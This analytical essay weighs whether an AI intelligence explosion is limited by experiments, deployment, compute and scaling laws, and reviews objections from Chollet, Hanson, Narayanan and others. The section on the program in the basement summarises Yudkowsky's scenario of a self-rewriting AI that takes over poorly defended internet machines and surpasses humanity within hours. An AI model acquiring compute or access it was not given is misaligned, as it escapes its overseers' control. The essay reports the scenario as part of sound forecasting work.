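AlphaGo Zero could learn quickly because Go can be played entirely on a computer. Developing new medicines and machines requires work in the physical world, so skeptics often conclude that an intelligence explosion would have to wait for laboratories and factories. Proponents reply that AI research needs neither. Both can be right, because skeptics are usually asking whether turning better AI into power over the world requires physical experiments, while proponents are asking whether improving AI does. AI could become far more capable within months while the rest of the world changed much more slowly.

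### Software and chips

Experiments in AI research need chips, but nobody has to mix chemicals, recruit patients or wait for a delivery. AI agents with access to a company's computers could therefore carry out every step themselves.

Designing a chip is also mostly computer work. Engineers describe the circuit in code and simulate its logic before anyone makes it. But a factory then has to build the circuit layer by layer on a disc of silicon, which takes hundreds of steps and roughly three months for an advanced chip. If engineers find an error that the simulations missed, they usually have to correct the design and send it through the factory again.

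Better chip manufacturing methods depend even more on physical trials. Engineers spend much of their time finding out why some chips on a silicon wafer don't work, and the cause may be a speck of dust or a slight unevenness in a layer a few atoms thick. They can simulate only the causes they already understand. If each trial takes three months, a factory can run at most four in succession each year, however fast its engineers think, though each trial can test many variations. A new factory takes years to build and needs machines that only a few companies know how to make.

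A software-only explosion would use existing chips, so it would avoid all of these delays. The delays matter more if software gains run out early and further progress needs new hardware.

### Learning on the job

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that software research is less self-contained than it looks, because AI has to learn the most important abilities outside the laboratory.

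Their main example is the self-driving car, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses at length. Its development resembles AlphaZero's self-play in that a better car can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which its developers use to improve it again. But AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. A car's mistakes can kill people, so developers had to expand each round of testing cautiously.

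The argument needs three premises:

1. Many important abilities depend on experience that nobody has recorded.
2. Simulations and practice in other fields can't replace that experience.
3. AI can gain the experience only as fast as people are willing to use it for real work.

The lack of records is an obstacle in many professions, because some knowledge is a trade secret and some consists of habits that nobody has written down. But an AI company can give its models access to its own code and experiments, and its staff work with those models every day. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's response to the essay, adds that AI companies face little regulation and already use their latest models. So even if AI needed years of practice to become a good lawyer, it could practice AI research inside the company.

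Cotra questioned the second premise in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a discussion with Narayanan about his views. She suggested that after 10 million rounds of practice on video games, an AI system might need only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. If a company could collect 100 examples a day, this would take just over three months instead of about 270 years. Narayanan agreed that such transfer from games to open-ended work would count strongly against his view. The evidence for such transfer is mixed so far. Training on mathematics and code has made models better at many other things, but the models that Epoch AI tested on its own work still did worst on tasks that required judgment.

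The AI Futures Project challenged the third premise by pointing out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. A future AI might also learn from that little practice, and slow testing would then matter much less. Teenagers have already spent many years learning how objects and people move, which makes the comparison a little unfair but also supports Cotra's point that general experience can replace a great deal of specific practice.

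AI can also gain experience from many people at once. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT had a few hundred million conversations a day. If there are 300 million, and each contains one minute of useful experience, that comes to five million hours, or about 2,500 working years, every day.

However, conversations rarely include the outcome. A lawyer who asks for help with a legal complaint may never tell the model whether the court accepted it. Even if every lawyer did, the model couldn't learn from the outcome of a year-long case until the year was over. Having millions of users solves a shortage of examples, but it doesn't make results arrive sooner. The deployment argument is therefore most convincing for work such as running a company or a long clinical trial, where results come late and mistakes do serious harm. It is weakest for AI research, where many results arrive within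 days and a failed experiment doesn't injure anyone.

### From better AI to power

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. They divide the path from an idea to its effects into four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to adopt them, and changing organisations and laws to make good use of them. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

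"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals have good reason to be slow to adopt such tools. The AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for help with clinical decisions. Most had not waited for their hospitals to approve it.

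Widespread use doesn't necessarily mean large effects. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. In a 2026 note, Narayanan observed that many software teams have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained.

Slow adopters matter a great deal for economic growth, because a hospital that ignores AI gets no benefit from it. They matter less for power, since one company or government could gain a decisive advantage while everyone else hesitated. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted part of this argument in May 2026, when they wrote that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. For protection against such attackers, they rely on society building up its defences rather than on slow adoption.

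By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described the normal-technology framework as correct unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still expected that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Because the framework assumes there is no discontinuity, it can't be used as evidence that an intelligence explosion won't happen, though it may still be right that much of the economy would respond slowly to one.

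### Inference from little data

To invent a medicine or a weapon, an AI system would need to know things that nobody has discovered yet. The time it needed for experiments would depend partly on how much it could work out from existing data.

Yudkowsky thinks people use only a tiny part of the information in what they observe. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he wrote that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not yet as its leading hypothesis.

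Information theory allows a few observations to distinguish among many theories. Picking out one of N equally likely theories takes at least log₂N bits of information. Twenty yes-or-no observations can supply 20 bits, enough to identify one theory among about a million, and a single video frame can contain millions of bits.

But observations can separate two theories only if the theories predict different things. By Bayes' rule,

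odds of A over B afterwards = odds before × P(observation if A is true) / P(observation if B is true)

If two theories make an observation equally likely, the observation doesn't change the odds between them, however long anyone thinks about it. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple falling near the Earth's surface differ by only about one part in a billion, which no ordinary video would reveal. A reasoner could prefer the simpler theory, but the apple's fall would not be evidence for it over the other.

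A simple explanation can also be wrong. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he predicted. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but that planet didn't exist. Einstein found the real explanation, general relativity, in 1915. Astronomers had known about Mercury's irregularity for over fifty years by then, so a better thinker might have saved them decades. But they still had to search the sky to learn that an unseen planet explained only the first case.

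Living things are harder to predict from simple laws. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the irregularity. A trial published in 1989 found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. The earlier data couldn't show whether irregular heartbeats were killing people or were mostly a sign of a damaged heart. A more intelligent doctor might have suspected that the drugs were dangerous, but would have needed a trial, or much better data about the heart, to be sure.

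### Proteins on a screen and in a laboratory

One experiment gives a rough idea of how much physical testing AI can save. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

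Onava, a protein company, made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design program, reported 19%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

At a success rate of 10.9%, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, if the results are independent. At a rate of 1%, it would need to test about 230 designs for the same chance. Better designs therefore make the experiment much smaller, but they may save little time, because a laboratory can test many designs at the same time.

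The success rate also varied widely by target. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18 successes for one target and 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. If OpenAI divided the designs evenly, the success rate ranged from about 28% to under 2%. At the lowest rate, a laboratory would need to test about 150 designs for a 90% chance of at least one success.

The models did much better when they started from proteins that already worked. They redesigned the parts of small antibodies that attach to a target, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound. In a similar test on pieces of antibodies used as medicines, 66% of the 272 new versions still bound.

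OpenAI also tested its models in simulation, using a benchmark called MotifBench. Its best internal model produced acceptable designs 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. A program judged these designs, so the results don't show how many would work in a laboratory. When OpenAI described an earlier protein model, it warned that computer-only tests are "often of limited value" because better scores may not make a model more useful in the real world.

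The simulations themselves depend on earlier experiments. Developers trained the main programs for predicting protein structure on a public database of laboratory measurements that biologists have been building since 1971. AI can reuse this work almost instantly, but many fields have no comparable database.

Binding is only an early step towards a medicine. Researchers still have to check that the protein does not bind to other targets, remains stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe. Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that reach human trials fail. AI could lower that rate by choosing better candidates, but researchers would still have to wait to see how patients respond.

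### When a fifth of the time is waiting

Suppose a team takes five years to develop a new battery. It spends four years thinking, designing and analysing results. The other year goes on six tests, one after another, in which the team charges and discharges a battery for two months to see how it ages. The team therefore spends a fifth of its time waiting. If w is that fraction and AI makes the rest of the work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

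1 / (w + (1−w)/s)

With w at 0.2, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 3.6 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times as fast makes it 4.8 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the year of tests would remain, so the project could go at most five times as fast. Economists make the same point about whole economies. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who say that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

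But the fraction can change. If AI predicts the results of three tests well enough for the team to skip them, the wait falls to six months and the limit doubles. If the remaining three tests don't depend on each other, the team can run them at the same time and wait only two months.

| Tests | Total waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
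| Six, one after another | 12 months | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| Three, one after another | 6 months | 5.6 times | 10 times |
| Three at once | 2 months | 8.8 times | 30 times |

Parallel trials can help even when each test depends on the result of the last. If every test has two possible results, the team can prepare for both and run all the possible follow-up tests immediately. Covering six steps then takes 63 tests instead of 6, but they all finish in two months. With ten possible results per test, it would take 111,111 tests. The team must also know the possible results in advance, and finding them is often the purpose of the research.

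In medicine, larger trials can save time as well. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their covid vaccine or a placebo to more than 40,000 people, then had to wait until enough of them caught the disease to show whether the vaccine worked. Twice as many volunteers would have produced the same number of infections in roughly half the time. Some of the later delay had nothing to do with biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the American drug regulator held a key meeting almost a month after the companies announced their results, possibly because it has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings.

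MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless expect advanced AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. In the battery example, the team can't achieve a tenfold speed-up unless it cuts its waiting to six months or less. They expect mathematics and computational biology to move fastest, and drug development and particle physics to move more slowly because experiments in those fields take so long or cost so much.

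Running more trials in parallel can't shorten the longest one. If a drug's side effects take ten years to appear, treating a million patients instead of a thousand won't reveal them in one year. Researchers can look for an earlier sign of the result or speed up the process, as battery engineers do when they heat a cell to age it faster, and AI might find many more such shortcuts. But someone has to wait for the real result at least once to know that a shortcut is reliable. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths, but a trial found that some of these drugs increased deaths.

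## Objections that deep learning weakened

Skeptics who point to laboratories and factories usually grant that AI could become very capable, but many earlier skeptics expected that computers would never understand a sentence, have an original idea or write a useful program. If those earlier skeptics were right, an intelligence explosion could not begin.

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, has since tested most of those expectations. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) distinguishes beliefs about whether machine intelligence is possible from beliefs about when it will arrive and how technology develops over the long run. New AI systems are good evidence about what machines can do, but weaker evidence about whether progress speeds up further progress. Their success can therefore refute an objection to capable AI without weakening the objections to an explosion.

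### Knowledge written by hand

For decades, programmers tried to build intelligent machines by writing down facts and rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s on that this would fail, because human skill doesn't consist of following rules. If hand-written rules were the only method, machines would never get far beyond narrow fields such as chess.

Dreyfus was largely right about rules, but deep learning doesn't need them. A network learns to predict text by adjusting billions of numbers, without anyone writing down what it should know about law or cooking. Dreyfus's argument allows for machines that don't follow rules, including neural networks, as Chalmers observes in a passage that lukeprog (2011) quotes in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections and replies on the forum LessWrong.

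The same list includes an objection by Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later studied the brain. Hawkins said that an explosion "will never happen" because intelligence comes mostly from experience and training, and people would have to train machines in one field after another. He was right that training matters, but a single long round of training on text now gives a model some competence in nearly every field that people write about. His objection still applies to skills that leave few written records, for which companies have to collect data or build practice environments.

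### Common sense and language

In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Computers could play strong chess, but they struggled with things a four-year-old does easily, such as recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room or answering a question.

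Neural networks have since become very good at recognising faces and answering questions. The old objection has weakened less for lifting and walking, which need a body. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, doubted that machines would match people overall, even if they surpassed them intellectually, because of people's physical abilities.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque devised a sharper test of common sense in 2011. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, what is too big? Answering requires knowing how objects fit into containers, because grammar doesn't settle it. The best program in a 2016 contest scored 58% on such questions, not much better than guessing. About three years later, language models were scoring around 90%, although nobody had given them explicit rules about how objects fit into containers.

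The philosopher John Searle objected that even a program that gave all the right answers would not understand them. No test score can refute this objection, because it concerns understanding, not performance. It also doesn't count against an intelligence explosion, since a system that designed better AI could contribute to one whether or not it understood anything.

### Software that writes software

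In 2000, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that hardware was improving exponentially while software remained slow and unreliable. If people could barely write reliable software, there was little reason to expect programs to write it for them, and so little reason to expect AI to help with AI research.

AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. A better model can also greatly speed up the people using it. In METR's pilot experiment, the newer of two models made researchers 1.8 times as fast at a piece of AI engineering.

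The objection still applies to parts of research where nobody can score the result automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR, whose own work is designing AI evaluations, asked models to design new ones. METR's staff considered none of them useful. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at work that is hard to score, so this gap may shrink too.

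### Original ideas

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate" anything. A reader of lukeprog's list made a similar but more specific objection in 2011, saying that software could prove fairly simple theorems but that proving something like Fermat's Last Theorem still took very smart people.

AI has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the claim about hard theorems no longer holds. The same reader thought that software able to prove such theorems would be much easier to build than general AI, which seems right. Models can prove such theorems and still fail to design a useful evaluation. In another of METR's tests, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

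The philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that machines could not match mathematicians. The theorem implies that for any consistent machine capable of simple arithmetic, there is a formula the machine can't prove, and Lucas claimed that people can see this formula to be true. Even if they can, his argument gives only one specially constructed formula for each machine. It doesn't rule out the machine proving theorems that mathematicians care about, or finding a better way to train a neural network.

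### Long tasks

In 2016, Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, offered the rule of thumb that AI could probably automate, immediately or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought.

Longer tasks are harder partly because mistakes accumulate. Suppose an agent makes a mistake it can't repair once every 87 minutes of work, on average, with work measured by how long it would take a skilled person. The agent will finish about half of all one-hour tasks but almost no tasks that take a full day. To finish half of all 27-hour tasks, it must average no more than about one such mistake every 39 hours.

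*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures this difficulty with a metric called the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

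The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two measurements used different tasks, so this rate need not match their estimate exactly.

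The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes people as exact, even when few people tried the task or some of them failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without that assumption. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, a difference of that size equals only about four months of progress. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

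The time horizon measures difficulty, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that an agent can work unsupervised for 27 hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

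METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear goals. The people METR times are new to the task, so an employee who already knew the project would usually finish sooner. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these differences make forecasts based on METR's trend badly misleading. He compared the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI performs in the companies' own work. One extrapolation gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

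Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation, not from METR's tests. METR's 27-hour horizon is for 50% success, and the horizon for 80% success is necessarily shorter. The gap also narrows to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google when Naam compares the same models. It is still too large to ignore, and it is consistent with Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's staff standard on real work.

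Short horizons on real work may matter less for an explosion than they seem to. According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of tasks that AI can do inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI's speedup of research at Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be right if AI helps mainly by doing a huge number of short tasks that people then fit together. In that case, the claim that AI can't sustain long projects could remain partly true while AI research accelerated, at least until the people became the bottleneck.

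### Chollet's essay, claim by claim

François Chollet's essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) mixes objections to capable AI with objections to an explosion. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

| Chollet's claim in 2017 | What it concerns | Standing in late 2026 |
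|---|---|---|
| General intelligence doesn't exist | Capable AI | Weakened |
| Intelligence depends on a body and an upbringing | Capable AI | Weakened |
| Exceptional intelligence doesn't bring exceptional power | AI's effects | Untested |
| Human brains never held back AI design | Explosion | Weakened |
| No AI will develop an AI greater than itself | Explosion | Undecided |
| Science advances at a steady pace despite growing resources | Explosion | Little affected |
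| Bottlenecks stop self-improving systems from exploding | Explosion | Little affected |

**General intelligence.** Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most possible problems have no pattern to find, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He illustrated this with a rule for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of another head at

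(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives about a 67% chance of heads on the next flip. It learns the bias of any coin and loses very little if the coin is fair. But it can't detect that heads and tails are strictly alternating, which a person would see at once. A person is therefore more general than the rule in any world that contains such patterns, even though neither beats chance across all possible sequences.

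Chollet also correctly observed that the AI systems of 2017 were "hyper specialized". A program that played Go could do nothing else, whereas a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

In 2019, Chollet made his doubts easier to test by publishing a set of puzzles called ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wrote in 2025, in a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that failing these puzzles meant "a near-total inability to adapt" to unfamiliar situations. He and his colleagues have since released two harder tests.

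| Test | Early result | GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive environments) | under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% with the standard setup, 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) give the early results. Mowshowitz reported in November that ARC Prize, which runs the tests, had verified the perfect score.

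These results make it hard to argue that AI can't handle unfamiliar problems. They are weaker evidence that AI learns efficiently, because a company can generate many similar puzzles for its models to practise on. The 30-point difference between the two setups also suggests that the model still benefits a good deal from software tailored to it. And mastering a new game doesn't show that an AI system can design a better learning system.

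**Bodies and upbringing.** Chollet asked how a newborn human brain would cope in an octopus's body, and concluded that intelligence can grow only along with a creature's senses and surroundings. Models without bodies have since learned to do advanced mathematics from text. This supports Yudkowsky's reply that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. A form of Chollet's claim remains in the argument about outside data, which is strongest in fields such as medicine.

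**Intelligence and power.** Chollet argued that if intelligence were decisive, people with extremely high IQs would already have taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that people's brains are too alike for this to be a good test, and that nobody could have predicted the Moon landing by studying the cleverest chimpanzees. Deep learning hasn't settled the disagreement, because no AI system yet surpasses people at everything.

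**Brains as a bottleneck.** Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times as fast would speed up progress about 50-fold, while making their computers a thousand times as fast would speed it up at most fivefold. His guess for researchers corresponds to a labour exponent of 0.57, almost the same as the 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula nine years later. But Greenblatt's exponent for compute, 0.45, implies that the faster computers would speed up progress 22-fold. He doesn't trust his formula for increases this large.

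METR found that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. This is evidence against Chollet, since extra cognitive labour could not have helped much if labour had never been scarce. METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Chollet's claim may become truer as AI makes labour plentiful and leaves companies short of chips.

**AI that develops better AI.** Chollet thought that only civilisation as a whole could produce superhuman AI, and that no such AI could then develop something greater than itself. He expected AI to join people and their tools in a process already under way. This describes 2026 quite well, because AI does much of the work but still needs people for the most important parts of training. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of collective human effort at Go in three days, but nothing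 comparable has happened in AI research.

**The pace of science.** Chollet argued that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, though far more people worked on it in the later period. He added in a later interview (AI Podcast Clips, *François Chollet*) that the rapidly growing number of published papers measures the resources science consumes, not its progress. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but blamed human bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to slow a single AI system.

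In *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains how much influence a person has. But he disagreed about the trend in scientific progress. He thought science was accelerating because scientists keep using their discoveries to build better tools, as when quantum physics led to better computers. The success of deep learning fits either view, since it came from both better tools and a very large increase in spending.

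**Bottlenecks.** Chollet expected that if one part of a system improved itself, other parts would start to hold it back. Yudkowsky replied that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy has kept growing. Anthropic's experience so far supports both views. Faster coding left its researchers waiting for chips and good ideas, but the company still sped up.

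### When better designers take longer

Another commenter on lukeprog's list, antigonus, explained in 2011 why capable AI might not lead to an explosion. Let f(x, y) be the time that a designer of intelligence x needs to build a system of intelligence y. If smarter designers are better at their work, f falls as x rises for a fixed y. But in an explosion each designer has to build something smarter than itself, so the relevant time is f(x, x+1), where y rises with x.

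For example, suppose people need ten years to build a machine, A, that is slightly more intelligent than they are. People would need 100 years to build the next machine, B, but A can do it in 20. A builds B five times as fast as people would, but this step still takes twice as long as building A.

Evidence that AI can write software, prove theorems and speed up research makes it much more believable that people can build A and that A will be useful. How long the second round takes depends on how much harder B is to build. In his objection, Hawkins had already imagined a computer that could design computers faster than itself, and granted that it might speed up progress for a while before it ran into limits.

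## Objections that deep learning strengthened

Deep learning made capable AI much easier to believe in, but it didn't produce the kind of AI that proponents had expected to cause an intelligence explosion. Most had imagined a single program that would rewrite its own code on modest hardware and surpass everyone else within days. The systems that companies built need huge amounts of computing power, and nobody can read their workings the way a programmer reads ordinary code.

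### The program in the basement

In 2007, on his website Self-Aware Systems, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a program with a model of its own code, hardware and logic. Such a program could reason about possible changes to itself and then make any of them.

Yudkowsky defended a similar picture against Hanson on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects both exchanges. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm. If the AI finds a better one, it can install the new algorithm in itself and approach the next problem with a better mind.

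Yudkowsky didn't think self-rewriting alone was enough. A compiler that speeds up other programs can also speed itself up, but only once. Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb, improved for a while and then stalled. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall like Eurisko or to explode, because anything in between would require returns that diminish at just the right rate. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more but grows if each leads to 1.0006.

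Past that threshold, an AI could far surpass humanity in "weeks or hours". Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. If the AI needed more computing power, it could take over poorly defended machines on the internet. A small team might therefore set off an intelligence explosion without anyone noticing, a scenario he called a "brain in a box in a basement".

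Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s to help it build better tools. The team was far ahead of its time when it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

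### Who predicted better?

Much of the debate was about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, and guessed that people needed about ten more deep insights to build an AI. Hanson thought it was mostly content, meaning the facts, skills and routines that a mind accumulates. He compared a mind to New York, which nobody would leave for an empty desert city with a better street plan. Even twenty insights that each doubled an AI's power would make it only a million times more powerful, which he considered nowhere near enough to overtake the world.

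Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead. AI projects in 2008 used incompatible designs, so Yudkowsky expected each project's improvements to stay within that project. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with many designs and then converge on a standard one, which makes improvements easy to share.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who looks better in late 2026 |
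|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written collection of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Probably not | Yudkowsky |
| Will one system be able to do many kinds of work? | Yes | No, there will be many specialists (as Yudkowsky understood him) | Yudkowsky |
| Does AI need a large stock of human knowledge? | Not much | Yes | Mostly Hanson |
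| Does AI need enormous computing power? | No | More than Yudkowsky thought | Hanson |
| Will improvements spread between projects? | Hardly | Yes | Hanson |

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of their predictions, concluded that Hanson had done a little better. Its best evidence is that AI developers can share improvements. Nearly all leading developers now use the Transformer, so an improvement to it can help all of them. People can even average the weights of two related image models and get a working blend of both.

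Yudkowsky deserves more credit now than the 2023 review gave him. It left open whether an AI that could do one demanding job could also learn many others, and today's models can. Hanson was also much too pessimistic about timing. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

The evidence on insights is mixed. The Transformer accounts for a large share of past progress in algorithms, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation of a few powerful ideas. But Google published the design, so its rivals could use it too. Neither man was betting on neural networks. When someone asked Yudkowsky whether he was using them, he answered, "I think emphatically not."

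### The price of each improvement

Yudkowsky believed that AI would need little hardware, partly because of evidence from biology. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. He inferred that evolution had reached human intelligence without exponentially more computing power for each equal step toward it, and that well-designed AI could do the same.

Deep learning has needed exponentially more computing power. The boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose designers ran it on graphics chips so they could make it much larger. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase.

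A scaling law describes what developers get in return. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls with training compute, C, roughly as

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the error by about 11%. Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. This is why people say that capability rises with the logarithm of resources, meaning that each equal step in capability takes ten times the resources of the one before.

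Companies have kept up the pace by buying more chips. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total capacity available to run AI agents grew faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Epoch AI expects that growth to slow.

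In a software-only explosion, better algorithms would have to replace this growth in hardware. If efficiency gains work like extra compute, halving the error would take 20 doublings of efficiency. That would take about 15 years at the recent pace of 2.5-fold a year, or a year and a half if AI made software improve ten times as fast. So efficiency could grow explosively while capability, measured by error, grew much less.

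Proponents can reply that prediction error is a poor measure of ability, since a small drop in error can be the difference between a model that fails at a job and one that does it well. They can also say that a scaling law describes only the algorithms people have found so far, and that much more efficient ones must be possible because the human brain runs on about 20 watts. Yudkowsky later blamed the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" for AI's dependence on huge computing power. His claim is hard to test before someone finds a much better algorithm, but if true, it would be a reason to expect a great deal from smarter researchers.

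### Minds that nobody can edit

In the basement scenario, the program had to understand itself. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog that hosted the 2008 debate, wrote that an AI that fully understood every line of its code could change itself without trial and error. Another reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff*, objected that he seemed to assume most of an AI would be written in its code.

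The objection has held up well. Programmers can read the program that trains a language model, but the model consists of billions of unlabeled numbers that training has adjusted. If a model is bad at choosing experiments, nobody can look up the numbers responsible and correct them. The model could rewrite the training program, but it would usually have to train another model to find out whether the change helped, so improvement would take months of experiments and training rather than an afternoon of editing.

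Yudkowsky had similarly argued that a superhuman AI would leave people behind because the brain is a "huge mass of spaghetti code" that nobody designed for upgrades. A trained network is also hard to upgrade by hand, though developers can copy it, test the copies and train them further.

Proponents reply that AI doesn't need to understand itself to build something better. People have improved neural networks for more than a decade without being able to interpret them. This is a good answer, but proponents who use it lose the main reason for expecting an explosion within hours.

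### Gradual and sudden progress

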